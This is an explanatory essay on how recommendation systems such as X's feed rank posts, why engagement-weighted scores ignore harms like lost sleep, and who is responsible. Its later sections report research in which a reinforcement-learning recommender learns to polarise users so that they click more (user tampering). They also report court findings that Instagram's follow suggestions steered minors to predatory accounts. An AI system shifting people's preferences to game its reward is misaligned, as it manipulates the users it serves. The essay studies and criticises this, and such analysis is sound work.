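# Why recommendation algorithms cannot assess the consequences of their outputs, and who is responsible for them

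## How a recommendation system decides what to show

A recommendation system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items for a particular user. The items may be posts on Facebook or X, videos on YouTube, films on Netflix, products on Amazon, or accounts the user might want to follow. In the 2000s, social network feeds showed people the posts from accounts they subscribed to. Resharing buttons then let posts spread from one person's network to another's. The large platforms have since moved towards feeds that select posts using predictions about the individual user, and subscriptions count for less. Arvind Narayanan traces this history in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and gives TikTok's For You page as the famous example of a feed based on such predictions.

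Critics blame recommendation systems for compulsive scrolling, political anger and harm to teenagers, and courts are now hearing lawsuits over some of these claims. Whether the software, the people who build it or the company that runs it is to blame depends a good deal on what the software computes. At its core, it estimates what the user will do next and adds those estimates together.

Four parties shape any feed. The user opens the app and scrolls. Content creators supply the posts. Designers choose or build the system's data, models, objective and weights. The operator is the company that deploys the system, sets its business goals and can change it or switch it off. On X (formerly Twitter), the operator is X and the designers are its engineers and product managers. X is also the best worked example because, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency,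 researchers say* (2026), it is the only major social network to have opened parts of its recommender's code.

### One request, from candidates to feed

Suppose a user opens the For You feed on X. The stages described below come from the documentation that X (2026) released with its code in May. Most of the quantities come from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walkthrough whose author used AI to help read the larger August code release.

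The system first fetches the user's recent history (likes, replies, shares) and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts through two components. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from followed accounts, while Phoenix searches the rest of the network. One part of Phoenix turns the user's features and history into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and another part turns every post into a vector of the same length. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products gives a measure of how well the user and post match, and Phoenix keeps the posts with the highest values. This measure is crude but fast enough to compute for millions of posts. The resulting pool contains a few thousand candidates.

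Before scoring posts, the system filters out duplicates, old posts, posts the user wrote or has already seen, and posts from authors or with keywords the user has blocked or muted.

The remaining candidates go to the ranker, a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. For each candidate, it outputs the probability that this user will take each of a list of actions. The May documentation lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, opening a photo, following the author, and four negative actions (tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting). JOPR counts about sixty predictions in the August code, some of them quantities such as the number of seconds the user will spend on the post. The designers built the ranker so that candidates cannot affect one another's predictions, which lets X store the scores and reuse them if the user refreshes within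 three minutes.

Next, the system combines each post's predictions into a ranking score, adjusts the scores using a few rules, and selects the top 50 posts. A final check removes posts that X's safety systems have labelled as harmful or unwanted, such as spam and gore, with stricter rules for posts from strangers than for posts from accounts the user follows. About 35 posts reach the screen. The advertising system may move some of them so that ads appear only next to posts it classifies as safe for brands.

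### The ranking score

The combining step is a weighted sum:

**score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)**

For example, a ranker might predict that a user has a 0.10 chance of liking post A, a 0.02 chance of commenting on it and a 0.40 chance of watching it to the end. For post B, the chances might be 0.05, 0.08 and 0.30. The designers might have set the weights at 1 for a like, 10 for a comment and 2 for watching to the end.

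| | Like | Comment | Watch to end | Score with weights 1, 10, 2 | Score with weights 1, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.80 = **1.10** | 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.80 = **0.94** |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.05 + 0.80 + 0.60 = **1.45** | 0.05 + 0.16 + 0.60 = **0.81** |

Post B ranks first, with a score of 1.45 to post A's 1.10. If someone changes the comment weight in the settings file from 10 to 2, post A ranks first, 0.94 to 0.81, even though the posts, the user and the predictions are the same. The order flips at a comment weight of about 4.2.

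If a like earned the platform 1 point, a comment 10 and a full viewing 2, the score would be the average number of points the platform could expect from showing this post to this user. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, since doubling every weight doubles every score.

X's weights became public on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the release, lists most of them, and JOPR adds the figure for viewing time.

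| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copy the link to the post | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Share by other means | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Open an external link | 0.2 |
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
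| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the probability that this particular viewer will act, and the formula does not count the likes or reports a post has already received. People soon divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly announced that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code the next day to correct this. According to X, the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. For typical values, the report term therefore subtracts less than half of what the like term adds (468 divided by 1,000 or more). Reports are so rare that their weight has to be very large to noticeably affect the score. Reports that people have already made can still matter in other ways, because they feed later training and may trigger moderation.

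The system then adjusts the score using several rules that are not predictions about the user. If an author has more than one candidate post, the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. The system can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. A further step gives up some score to make neighbouring posts less alike. The August code also has a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, with a comment quoting the relevant statute. The designers have to write rules like these for anything they want from a feed that the predicted actions don't capture.

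### Where the probabilities come from

The predictors learn from logged behaviour through supervised learning. Each time the app shows a post, the platform records who saw it, what that person had done before and what they did next. This produces a very large set of examples with known outcomes, such as 1 if the user liked the post and 0 if not. In training, the model outputs a probability *p* that the user will act, and a formula penalises the error, typically −log *p* if the user acted and −log(1 − *p*) if not. An optimisation procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's internal parameters to lower the average penalty. If training has gone well, about one in ten of the posts with a predicted like probability of 0.10 will get a like. *Understanding Algorithms and Platform Design* (Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues, 2026), a primer for judges, points out that platforms treat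 pauses, scroll speed and rewatching as signs of preference even when they are incidental. The logs also contain no responses to posts that earlier versions of the system never showed.

Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of known correct answers. The system picks an item, receives a reward (a number the designers define, such as one point per minute watched) and adjusts how it picks to increase the total reward. In the standard form, that total is *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …, where each *r* is the reward at one step and *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. When *γ* is 0, only the next reward counts, but when it is near 1, the system can pick an item for its effect on what the user does next week, which is called long-horizon optimisation. The simplest related method is the bandit, which balances showing items with a good record against trying items with little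 record. X's code includes a bandit for picking which little-seen post to promote, but it is switched off by default. X's main ranking uses supervised prediction followed by the weighted sum.

Designers cannot use either method to decide whether a comment should weigh 10 or 2. For that, companies mostly run A/B tests. They randomly assign users to the current weights or a new set, then compare the two groups on some measure, such as the share of users who come back the following week. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of the new weights. X's code supports such experiments. It can sort each pair of post and viewer into one of a hundred stable buckets and withhold the post in a chosen share of those buckets. An A/B test can show convincingly that a change raised the measure, but not whether the measure was the right one. Automating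 the search for good weights does not solve this, since somebody still has to choose what the search maximises.

Two kinds of numbers in a recommender are often called "weights". Training sets the model's millions or billions of parameters, and nobody picks them individually. The weights in the ranking formula are a few dozen constants in a configuration file, and people choose them for reasons that vary by company.

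### Engagement, objective and proxy

An objective is the quantity that a system is trained or set to maximize. The objective of X's predictors is accuracy, so correctly predicting that a user will report a post counts as a success, just as correctly predicting a like does. Likes are favored over reports only at the next stage, where the objective is the weighted sum and the designers choose which weights are positive and which are negative.

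Nearly everything in that sum is engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. The operator ultimately wants revenue and users who return, and Narayanan allows that it may also want something more civic. But it cannot use these goals to choose between two posts, because there is no good way to measure how one choice among thousands affects a user's loyalty a year later. Engagement data is available immediately for every post, so the operator uses it as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what it actually wants. On platforms funded by advertising, engagement is a fairly good proxy for revenue, since users who spend more time in the app see more advertisements and, as Costello and colleagues add, produce more behavioural data that helps sell those advertisements.

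A proxy can stop tracking its target once a system optimizes for it. YouTube ranked videos by the likelihood of a click until 2012, and creators responded with lurid thumbnails. It then switched to expected watch time, which credits a video with only one minute if the user abandons it after a minute. X's reply predictor is a more recent example. People reply to friends, but they also reply to posts that infuriate them, and the probability of a reply does not by itself distinguish the two. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes a post by Nikita Bier, X's head of product until this summer, conceding that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" and that the company knew angry replies brought people more of it.

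To fix this, X raised the value of predicted replies to friends. Bier called the change a "15x boost", but by JOPR's reading of the code it is smaller, adding 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, and applies only to original posts from people the user follows who follow back. If the predicted chance of a reply to such a post is 0.08, the reply term rises from 0.4 to 1.6. Bier said the change cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but X has published no data that would let outsiders check this. The designers had also changed the inputs, which training could not have done. Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026) reported that when X changed how it ordered replies in July, Bier explained that data on mutual follows "was missing from the algo".

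### From Twitter's formula to language-model rankers

Twitter first published ranking code in 2023. The formula had the same structure as today's, but some of the weights were very different. Social Media Today listed 0.5 for a like and 1 for a retweet, the same as in August 2026, but 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, called the release "highly redacted". Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that the file of weights had already changed once since publication, and that platforms adjust such numbers often.

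As far as the public record shows, X's present system dates from January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) describes the code released on 20 January, which centres on a transformer that X adapted from Grok-1, a large language model by the AI company xAI. Designers of earlier recommenders spent much of their effort on hand-crafting features, which describe users and posts to the model. X states that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb, and that the transformer learns what is relevant from sequences of user engagement.

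The ranker takes only its architecture from the language model Grok-1, and it does not read each post or consider whether the user should see it. It looks up users and posts through hashed codes and outputs the same action probabilities as before. A separate service, Grox, handles language understanding. It sorts posts into categories, detects spam and enforces X's rules. *x-algo*, a developer's file-by-file study of the May code, also treats the scoring formula and the Grok pipeline that judges content as separate parts. Other researchers have tried a different design, in which language models judge the values a post expresses.

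Outsiders can learn more from the code X released in August than from the code it released in January. The January code appeared to lack the weights, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, and without them nobody could tell what the system favoured. The August release added the weights and the code X uses to train and run the ranker. According to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, a German report from the following day, Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, said the aim was to let people audit and criticise the ranking. Outsiders can now see what X has set its system to maximise, but they still cannot reconstruct why a given person saw a given post, because the data for trying out the code are synthetic and the test models are small.

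The weights have kept changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the code by a user named Mick, the weight on "not interested" goes from −43.2 in August through three intermediate values to −55.72 by about the start of December. The like weight rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period, so the penalty fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. Mick interprets the change as a larger penalty, which is correct in absolute terms but not relative to a like.

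Creators watch these figures closely. Within days of the August release, Social Media Today told brands that the best way to reach more people on X was to get users to copy and share links. X has since begun using a Grok-based check to label posts that try to elicit replies, shares or clicks. According to X, a post labeled for eliciting replies gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick found that the system uses the labels when it assembles a feed, but could not confirm that the final setting, in the ranking itself, was turned on.

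## The argument that a recommender has no notion of harm or benefit

X's ranker does not predict whether a user will sleep badly after seeing a post, and X's published formula has no weight for sleep. Some critics conclude that a recommender has no notion of harm or benefit. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued this in *Human Compatible* (2019) and in later lectures and interviews. When a World Economic Forum podcast host suggested that such an algorithm doesn't care about people because it knows nothing about them, Russell agreed that "it doesn't know that human beings exist at all". It has only a click history for each person, which records the last hundred or thousand items it presented and whether the person clicked on them.

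WIRED's 2018 essay *Up Next* describes the same thing from a user's side. The author had used Pinterest for baby clothes and soup recipes, then found a board of anti-Islamic memes while researching disinformation. After the author spent one night clicking, the feed filled with far-right videos and Russian-language craft projects. Pinterest's algorithms, the author wrote, "don't register a difference between suggesting duckie balloons and serving up extremist propaganda".

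### The argument in steps

Russell has not numbered the premises, but they come out roughly like this:

1. A recommender orders items by a score, and its designers set it to put the highest-scoring items first.
2. The score depends only on predictions of recorded behaviour, such as clicks and watch time.
3. An item can be bad for a person without lowering the score, and good for a person without raising it.
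4. Nobody has added a term for what is good or bad for the person.
5. So if two items differ only in how good or bad they are for the person, the recommender scores them the same.

On this view, any harm is a by-product. When the podcast's other host asked whether somebody had built polarisation into the algorithms, Russell gave the companies the benefit of the doubt and said probably not. But when an algorithm earns billions, people inside the company face strong pressure to leave it alone.

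Premises 1 and 2 describe the engineering but simplify it slightly, since real feeds also have filters and rules about variety. Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) supports it with the observation that clicks and views mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions. A model trained on them therefore learns much more about what people react to than about what they would choose on reflection.

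Premise 4 is different because it is about what people have done, and a company could make it false by changing the formula. Russell's wider theory fits this reading. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest". The trouble comes from leaving things out of the objective. Russell also holds, more controversially, that recommenders learn to change what people want, but the five steps above don't depend on that claim or on the software being clever. The New Statesman quotes Russell's view that content algorithms are not "particularly intelligent" but still have "more power over people's cognitive intake than any dictator in human history".

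### Four abilities

People who disagree about whether a recommender can assess consequences often have different abilities in mind. A consequence might be, for example, that a video keeps a teenager awake until two in the morning.

*Observing* the outcome means that the system receives some record of the lost sleep, perhaps from a survey or a smartwatch. *Representing* it means that some quantity inside the model varies with tiredness, whether or not anyone has labelled that quantity. *Predicting* it means estimating, before showing the video, how much sleep this user will lose by watching it. *Valuing* it means that the lost sleep counts against the video in the ranking.

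A system can have some of these abilities without the others. A life insurer's model predicts deaths quite accurately, but nothing in it represents death as bad. A rule that stops autoplay at 10 p.m. helps protect users' sleep without observing or predicting it.

X's ranker arguably has all four for one narrow kind of outcome, user reports. The logs record reports, the model predicts them, and the formula counts them heavily against a post. But a report is only a proxy for harm, as a like is for enjoyment. People report posts they merely disagree with, and a teenager who stays up watching a series she loves will not report it. So "no notion of harm" is too strong a description of X's formula, though it is accurate for any harm that doesn't make the user press one of the negative buttons.

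### Two posts that score 1.2

The equal-score case shows how leaving out harm affects a ranking. Suppose the example weights are the same as before (1, 10 and 2) and a user opens the app at 11:30 p.m.

| | Like | Comment | Watch to end | Score | Sleep lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post C, a cooking clip | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 + 0.50 + 0.60 = **1.20** | 0 minutes |
| Post D, part one of a cliffhanger | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.80 = **1.20** | 40 minutes |

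The weighted sum that gives each item its score does not include the harm the item does. Posts C and D therefore get the same score no matter how much harm each one does, even if post D makes the user lose four hours of sleep.

Exact ties are rare, but this one matters because the slightest difference in score would break it. If post D scored 1.21, it would rank first, however much sleep people lost over it. Because harm has a weight of zero, no amount of it can offset even the smallest gain in predicted engagement.

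A designer could subtract 0.01 points for each predicted minute of lost sleep. Post D would then score 1.20 − 0.40 = 0.80 and fall below the cooking clip. The designer would need a prediction of sleep loss, which is hard to get. The designer would also have to decide that 100 minutes of sleep are worth one point, the same as a like predicted with certainty, and could not derive that value from engagement data.

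A recommender that ignores harm will still show harmful items more often than chance if harm is positively correlated with engagement. If the two follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions) with correlation *ρ*, an item whose engagement score is *k* standard deviations above average has an expected harm *ρk* standard deviations above average. X selects around 50 posts from a few thousand, roughly the top 2%, which on a bell curve begins about two standard deviations above average. With a modest correlation of 0.3, the expected harm of posts at that threshold would be 0.6 standard deviations above average. A negative correlation would make the same ranking reduce harm, also by accident. Facebook's data point towards a positive correlation. According to Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the company surveyed users about which posts were "bad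 for the world" and found that posts with higher reach were more likely to be rated that way.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a stronger result. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of these attributes. If the machine's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective has fallen to its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower a missing attribute further, use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes, and get a higher score, so it would not yet have reached a final state.

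The worked example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100, a limit that represents limited attention and screen space. With each attribute at 5, utility is 20. If the machine optimizes only revenue and engagement quality, it raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero. The sum it optimizes rises from 10 to 14.1, but the person's utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

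The theorem assumes that every gain requires a loss elsewhere, and that the machine optimises to the limit. Attention is scarce enough to make the first assumption reasonable for a feed, though wellbeing and engagement sometimes rise together. No real company meets the second. Still, the result helps explain Russell's remark on the podcast that "the better the AI, the worse the outcome", which he admitted sounds like a paradox.

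### When harm gets into the score anyway

Harm can affect the ranking even if the objective has no term for it, as long as it changes something the objective does include, most obviously by making users leave. Suppose the designers switch to long-horizon optimisation and count minutes watched over the coming year. Post D adds 40 minutes tonight. A user who spends an hour a day on the app would watch 21,900 minutes over the year, so if the post raises the chance of quitting by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss is about 22 minutes. Post D still adds about 18 minutes overall. It would reduce expected watch time only if it raised the chance of quitting by more than about 0.18 percentage points.

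So the system now responds to the harm only to the extent that it reduces viewing. If a user is miserable but keeps watching, there is no penalty. Harm can even count as a benefit, because the 40 minutes of sleep the user loses to post D are recorded as 40 minutes of watch time.

Departures are an especially poor sign of overuse, because the people affected are the ones who stay longest. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from New Mexico's lawsuit against Facebook's owner, Meta, cites internal company data in which the heaviest 1% of the state's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day on the platform. Under an objective based on time spent, those teenagers would be among the best results.

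### Harms that leave no record

A model can learn only from recorded outcomes. Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of advertisements showing earwax or toenail fungus. So few people click on any advertisement that the system treats a disgusting one as a success if 0.1% click on it, perhaps out of morbid curiosity. The system uses no data on the revulsion everyone else feels.

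A/B tests can also miss harms that take months to appear. If a new user finds the recommendations dull, or feels bad after a couple of hours of scrolling, a test can catch it, because fewer people in that group open the app the next day. But it will probably miss a user's realisation after six months that the app has brought nothing of lasting value, because few tests run that long and the company has made many other changes by then. Narayanan reports that Facebook ran one test for a year and found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over the full period. As an expert witness in New Mexico, Narayanan testified that Meta's common practice was to run very short experiments.

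Other harms happen off the platform. An internal Meta presentation from August 2022, quoted by the First Judicial District Court, found that 7.4% of Instagram's weekly teenage users were on the app at times "likely displacing sleep for most people". Even in this serious attempt to measure lost sleep, Meta had to infer it from the time of day teenagers used the app. A teenager who puts the phone down at 1 a.m. and lies awake until 3 a.m. looks the same in this data as one who falls asleep immediately.

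The harm also reaches people other than the user. A New Mexico police commander testified that sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a child's intimate pictures, does "collateral damage" to parents and grandparents. A head of school said that a single cruel or threatening Instagram post disrupts many people's day because everyone sees it. Some of those affected may not have an account. The judge adopted Meta's analogy of a polluting factory and found that the harm to children spreads from the platforms to families, schools, hospitals and the police.

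A/B tests don't help much in detecting collective harm. If a new feature damages a school or an election, users with and without the feature all live with the damage, so the test shows almost no difference between the two groups. Narayanan says experiments on users can't measure such harm even in theory. That may be a little strong, since an experiment could randomise whole towns or schools instead of individuals, but it is true of the tests that companies normally run.

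Whether a video made someone lose sleep depends on when that person would have gone to sleep without it, which no log contains. Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state, tried to measure effects of this kind using a 2023 survey of New Mexico students. He estimated that 15% of sleep-deprived students would not be sleep-deprived "but for" social media. He adjusted for other causes that the survey recorded, but an unrecorded cause could still distort the figure. Meta's expert disputed the analysis, and the judge accepted it. Even if the estimate is right, it covers the effect of social media as a whole on a population. It can't be used to identify which students make up the 15%, let alone which post kept any of them awake. A recommender choosing between two videos would need to estimate the effect of each one on a particular user.

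### Meta's test of June 2019

In June 2019, Meta staff examined which accounts Instagram was recommending to "groomers", the company's term for accounts it had identified as behaving in a predatory way towards children. The First Judicial District Court quotes the resulting document: "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens."

Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested ‘Groomers’ Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025) covered the same research when the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition and consumer regulator, presented it in an antitrust trial. Minors made up 27% of the follow recommendations to groomers, compared with 7% of those to adults in general. (The 26% counts people and the 27% counts recommendations, which may explain the small difference.) Over three months, Instagram recommended 2 million accounts held by minors to groomers. Racket News' *Matching Teens to "Groomers"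 Was Once Part of This Company's Business* cites a slide showing that 22% of the recommendations led to a follow request. Taking 22% of 2 million, as Racket News invites readers to do, does not give the number of children who received a request, because Instagram could recommend one child many times.

This result can happen without anyone intending it. Here, the system recommends accounts and predicts follows. Suppose an adult already follows several teenagers. Other accounts that follow those teenagers also follow some other teenagers, so the model represents all of these accounts with similar vectors. It therefore predicts that the adult is very likely to follow the other teenagers too, and puts them at the top of the suggestions. When the adult follows one, the log records a correct prediction, and the next round of training strengthens the pattern. The system does not need to use anyone's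 age or intentions at any step.

The same steps help a fifteen-year-old find the rest of the swimming team. A classmate and a predator can look very similar from the record of follows alone, and a suggestion that helps the classmate may endanger a child when it goes to the predator. This is another equal-score case, with a far worse *H*. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that "the product is very good at connecting people with interests", and that this holds when the interest is little girls. A recommendation that leads to a follow request 22% of the time is a good one when measured by predicted follows.

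The test is strong evidence of what the system recommended, but it does not establish how many children came to harm or how many of the adults would have found them by searching. The judgment also includes an October 2020 chat message in which a Meta employee blamed the feature People You May Know for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules. The judgment doesn't explain how the employee arrived at that number.

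Meta replied that the research was old and only one piece of its work on child safety. It told Bloomberg Law that it had begun restricting what it recommended to potentially suspicious adults in 2018, and that in 2021 it introduced technology that detects these adults by signs such as a teenager having blocked them. Instagram no longer recommends teenagers to these accounts or these accounts to teenagers. If the restriction works as Meta describes, it needed only a label for the suspicious accounts and a rule for handling them. Meta's staff could already label such accounts in 2019, at least well enough to count them, but the recommendations they counted show that the label gave little protection at that point.

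### How far "cannot" holds

All of this supports the claim that recommenders *do not* weigh most harms, but the claim that they *cannot* is harder to defend, partly because models learn things no one told them to learn. Netflix users once complained that the company seemed to be choosing thumbnails by race, showing Black users minor Black characters from a film. Netflix replied that it doesn't ask for anyone's race. Narayanan points out that both could be true, because viewing habits correlate with race and a model that looks for patterns in them can reconstruct something like it. Russell's line about recommenders not knowing that human beings exist fairly describes the labels in the data, but a click history contains a great deal of information about the person who produced it.

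Meta's researchers found that teenagers who said Instagram regularly made them feel bad about their bodies saw more "eating disorder adjacent" posts than other teenagers did, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025). tech360.tv, summarising the Reuters story, gives the shares as 10.5% of the feed against 3.3%. The finding is an association, so the system may have detected the insecurity from what these teenagers lingered on, the posts may have caused it, or both. In the first case, the model had a representation of something very close to harm and used it to supply more of these posts. If the system's objective gives harm no weight, representing it more accurately can make the outcome worse.

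Software can also recognise harmful content directly. Platforms run classifiers for hate speech, spam and gore, and a current language model can read a post about fasting and explain why it might be dangerous for someone with anorexia. According to tech360.tv, Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive content in the study of teenagers, but the failure of those particular tools does not show that recognition is impossible.

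A third objection is that designers can train a system on long-term outcomes. They could ask users a month later whether they were sleeping well, and train the model to predict the answer as it now predicts likes. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) lists research that optimises for diversity, fairness or a proxy for harm alongside engagement. All of this work needs data on the additional goal, which engagement logs don't provide.

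These objections refute the claim that a recommender cannot represent or predict harm. They are weaker against the claim about valuing, because recognising a harm and giving it weight are separate steps. Facebook, for example, trained a model on survey answers about which posts were "bad for the world". The model identified objectionable posts, and demoting them reduced how many of them people saw. But people also opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version, as Narayanan recounts. The company could still recognise the harm about as well as before, but had chosen to give it less weight.

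Sorting the four abilities by why current systems lack them gives a mixed answer:

| Ability | Missing by nature | Missing by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | What would have happened to this person otherwise; most harm to people who don't use the service | Sleep, mood and regret, which companies could ask about more often and over longer periods |
| Representing | Little; models already encode correlates of vulnerability | Labels and classifiers that would make those correlates usable for protection |
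| Predicting | Precision about individuals | Any prediction at all for harms on which nobody has collected data |
| Valuing | A source of values within engagement data | A negative weight on harms that the company can already detect |

Rough predictions of harm could still be useful if they are right on average, as predictions of engagement are. Narayanan notes that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, so engagement predictions are also poor for any single person.

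The claim that recommenders cannot assess consequences is closest to true when it comes to valuing them. A model trained on clicks learns which posts get clicks, but however accurate it becomes, nothing in the data makes a lost night's sleep count against a post. People have to add that value as a weight, a rule, a survey question to optimise for, or an instruction to a language model. Whether a machine could hold values of its own, as a moral agent does, is a separate question. But the need for people to supply the value doesn't explain why it is missing. An internal Meta presentation from June 2023, quoted in the New Mexico judgment, described the ranking of teenagers' feeds as "especially driven by engagement terms". Narayanan testified that Meta could build safety and wellbeing more closely into its optimisation and ask users more often what they truly value.

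It also matters where designers build a value into the system. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses a field experiment in which a platform temporarily changed the content people saw to improve their digital wellbeing. The recommender learned from users' responses to the new mix, and the evidence suggests that after the campaign it moved to a policy that matched content to users better and raised engagement. The paper calls this an "algorithmic nudge reversal", because the system's learning reversed the direction the campaign intended. It leaves open whether users ended up better or worse off, because the outcomes it studied were measures of engagement.

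## How a recommender can change its users without intending to

Recommenders learn from what users do, but they also influence it. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants that results from what the recommender showed. Russell's most disputed claim is that a system built to maximise clicks does best by causing such shifts. In *Human Compatible*, in a passage reproduced in Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us*, he argues that changing people's preferences "so that they become more predictable" gets more clicks than showing them what they already like, because a predictable person will click on more of what the system sends. Russell thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable in this sense, and finds it hard to imagine what a die-hard centrist would reliably click on.

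On the World Economic Forum podcast, Russell described the winning strategy as "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else", someone more susceptible to whatever comes next. Each item nudges the user only slightly, but a heavy user gets hundreds a day.

This goes further than the argument that a recommender has no notion of harm, because here the system gets its extra clicks by changing the user.

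### Two items and two steps

Suppose a recommender shows a user two items in a row. The user clicks on a neutral item with probability 0.5 at each step. The user clicks on the first extreme item with probability 0.4, but seeing it changes the user, who then clicks on a second extreme item with probability 0.9.

| First item | Second item | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 0.5 + 0.5 = **1.0** |
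| Neutral | Extreme | 0.5 + 0.4 = **0.9** |
| Extreme | Extreme | 0.4 + 0.9 = **1.3** |

A system that considers only the next click picks the neutral item, which scores 0.5 against 0.4 for the extreme one, but a system that adds up both steps starts with the extreme item, because the totals are then 1.3 and 1.0. With a discount factor *γ* on the second click, the extreme item wins when 0.4 + 0.9*γ* is more than 0.5 + 0.5*γ*, that is, when *γ* is more than 0.25. The system can therefore pick the extreme item even if it gives the second click much less weight than the first.

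Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, can find this plan using a simple table with a row for each click history and a column for each kind of item. Each entry estimates the total clicks that will follow from showing that kind of item to a user with that history. Early in training, the system shows items more or less at random. Users who have already seen an extreme item click on the next one nine times in ten, so the entry for showing them another settles near 0.9. The entry for showing an extreme item to a new user settles at the immediate clicks (0.4) plus the highest entry in the row for that user's updated history (0.9), which gives 1.3. The same sum for a neutral item gives 1.0.

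The change in the user's mind appears in the table only as a higher click rate in one row than in another. The method can work from that difference alone, without any row or column that represents a person, an opinion or persuasion.

The table also can't be used to tell whether a system is changing people or finding out about them. Suppose extreme items change nobody, but 40% of users always click on them and the rest never do, while everyone clicks on neutral items half the time. Showing an extreme item first gets an average of 0.4 clicks per user and reveals which users like extreme items. The system can then show those users a second extreme item and everyone else a neutral one, for another 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 clicks. The total is 1.1, compared with 1.0 from two neutral items. So a long-horizon system may show extreme items first even when they don't change anyone's preferences.

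### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) formally defined this worry in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. In their causal diagram of the recommendation problem, one path runs from a recommendation to the user's clicks and then to the reward, as the designers intend. Another runs from the recommendation to the user's opinions, then to later clicks and the reward. Tampering is *learnable* if the system can get more reward through the second path. The system *exploits* tampering if it sometimes recommends something different from what it would have recommended if trained the same way in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. This second definition excludes the sorting example above, because a system that only sorts people would behave the same way in both worlds.

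Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a limit of 0.75. They based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's positions.

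The Q-learning system developed a three-phase strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing a left-wing user with centrist and left-wing posts. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked on. Then it switched to left-wing posts for the rest of the session and collected clicks from a user who was now more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise the centrist, so it showed that user mostly centrist posts.

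A much simpler recommender did about as well. It picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the one that had the best record. Tampering therefore gained the Q-learning system very little, but the system learned the same strategy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. They used the basic table version of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. The neural-network versions used in industry have no such guarantee, so they might miss the strategy.

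### Incentives that a short horizon hides

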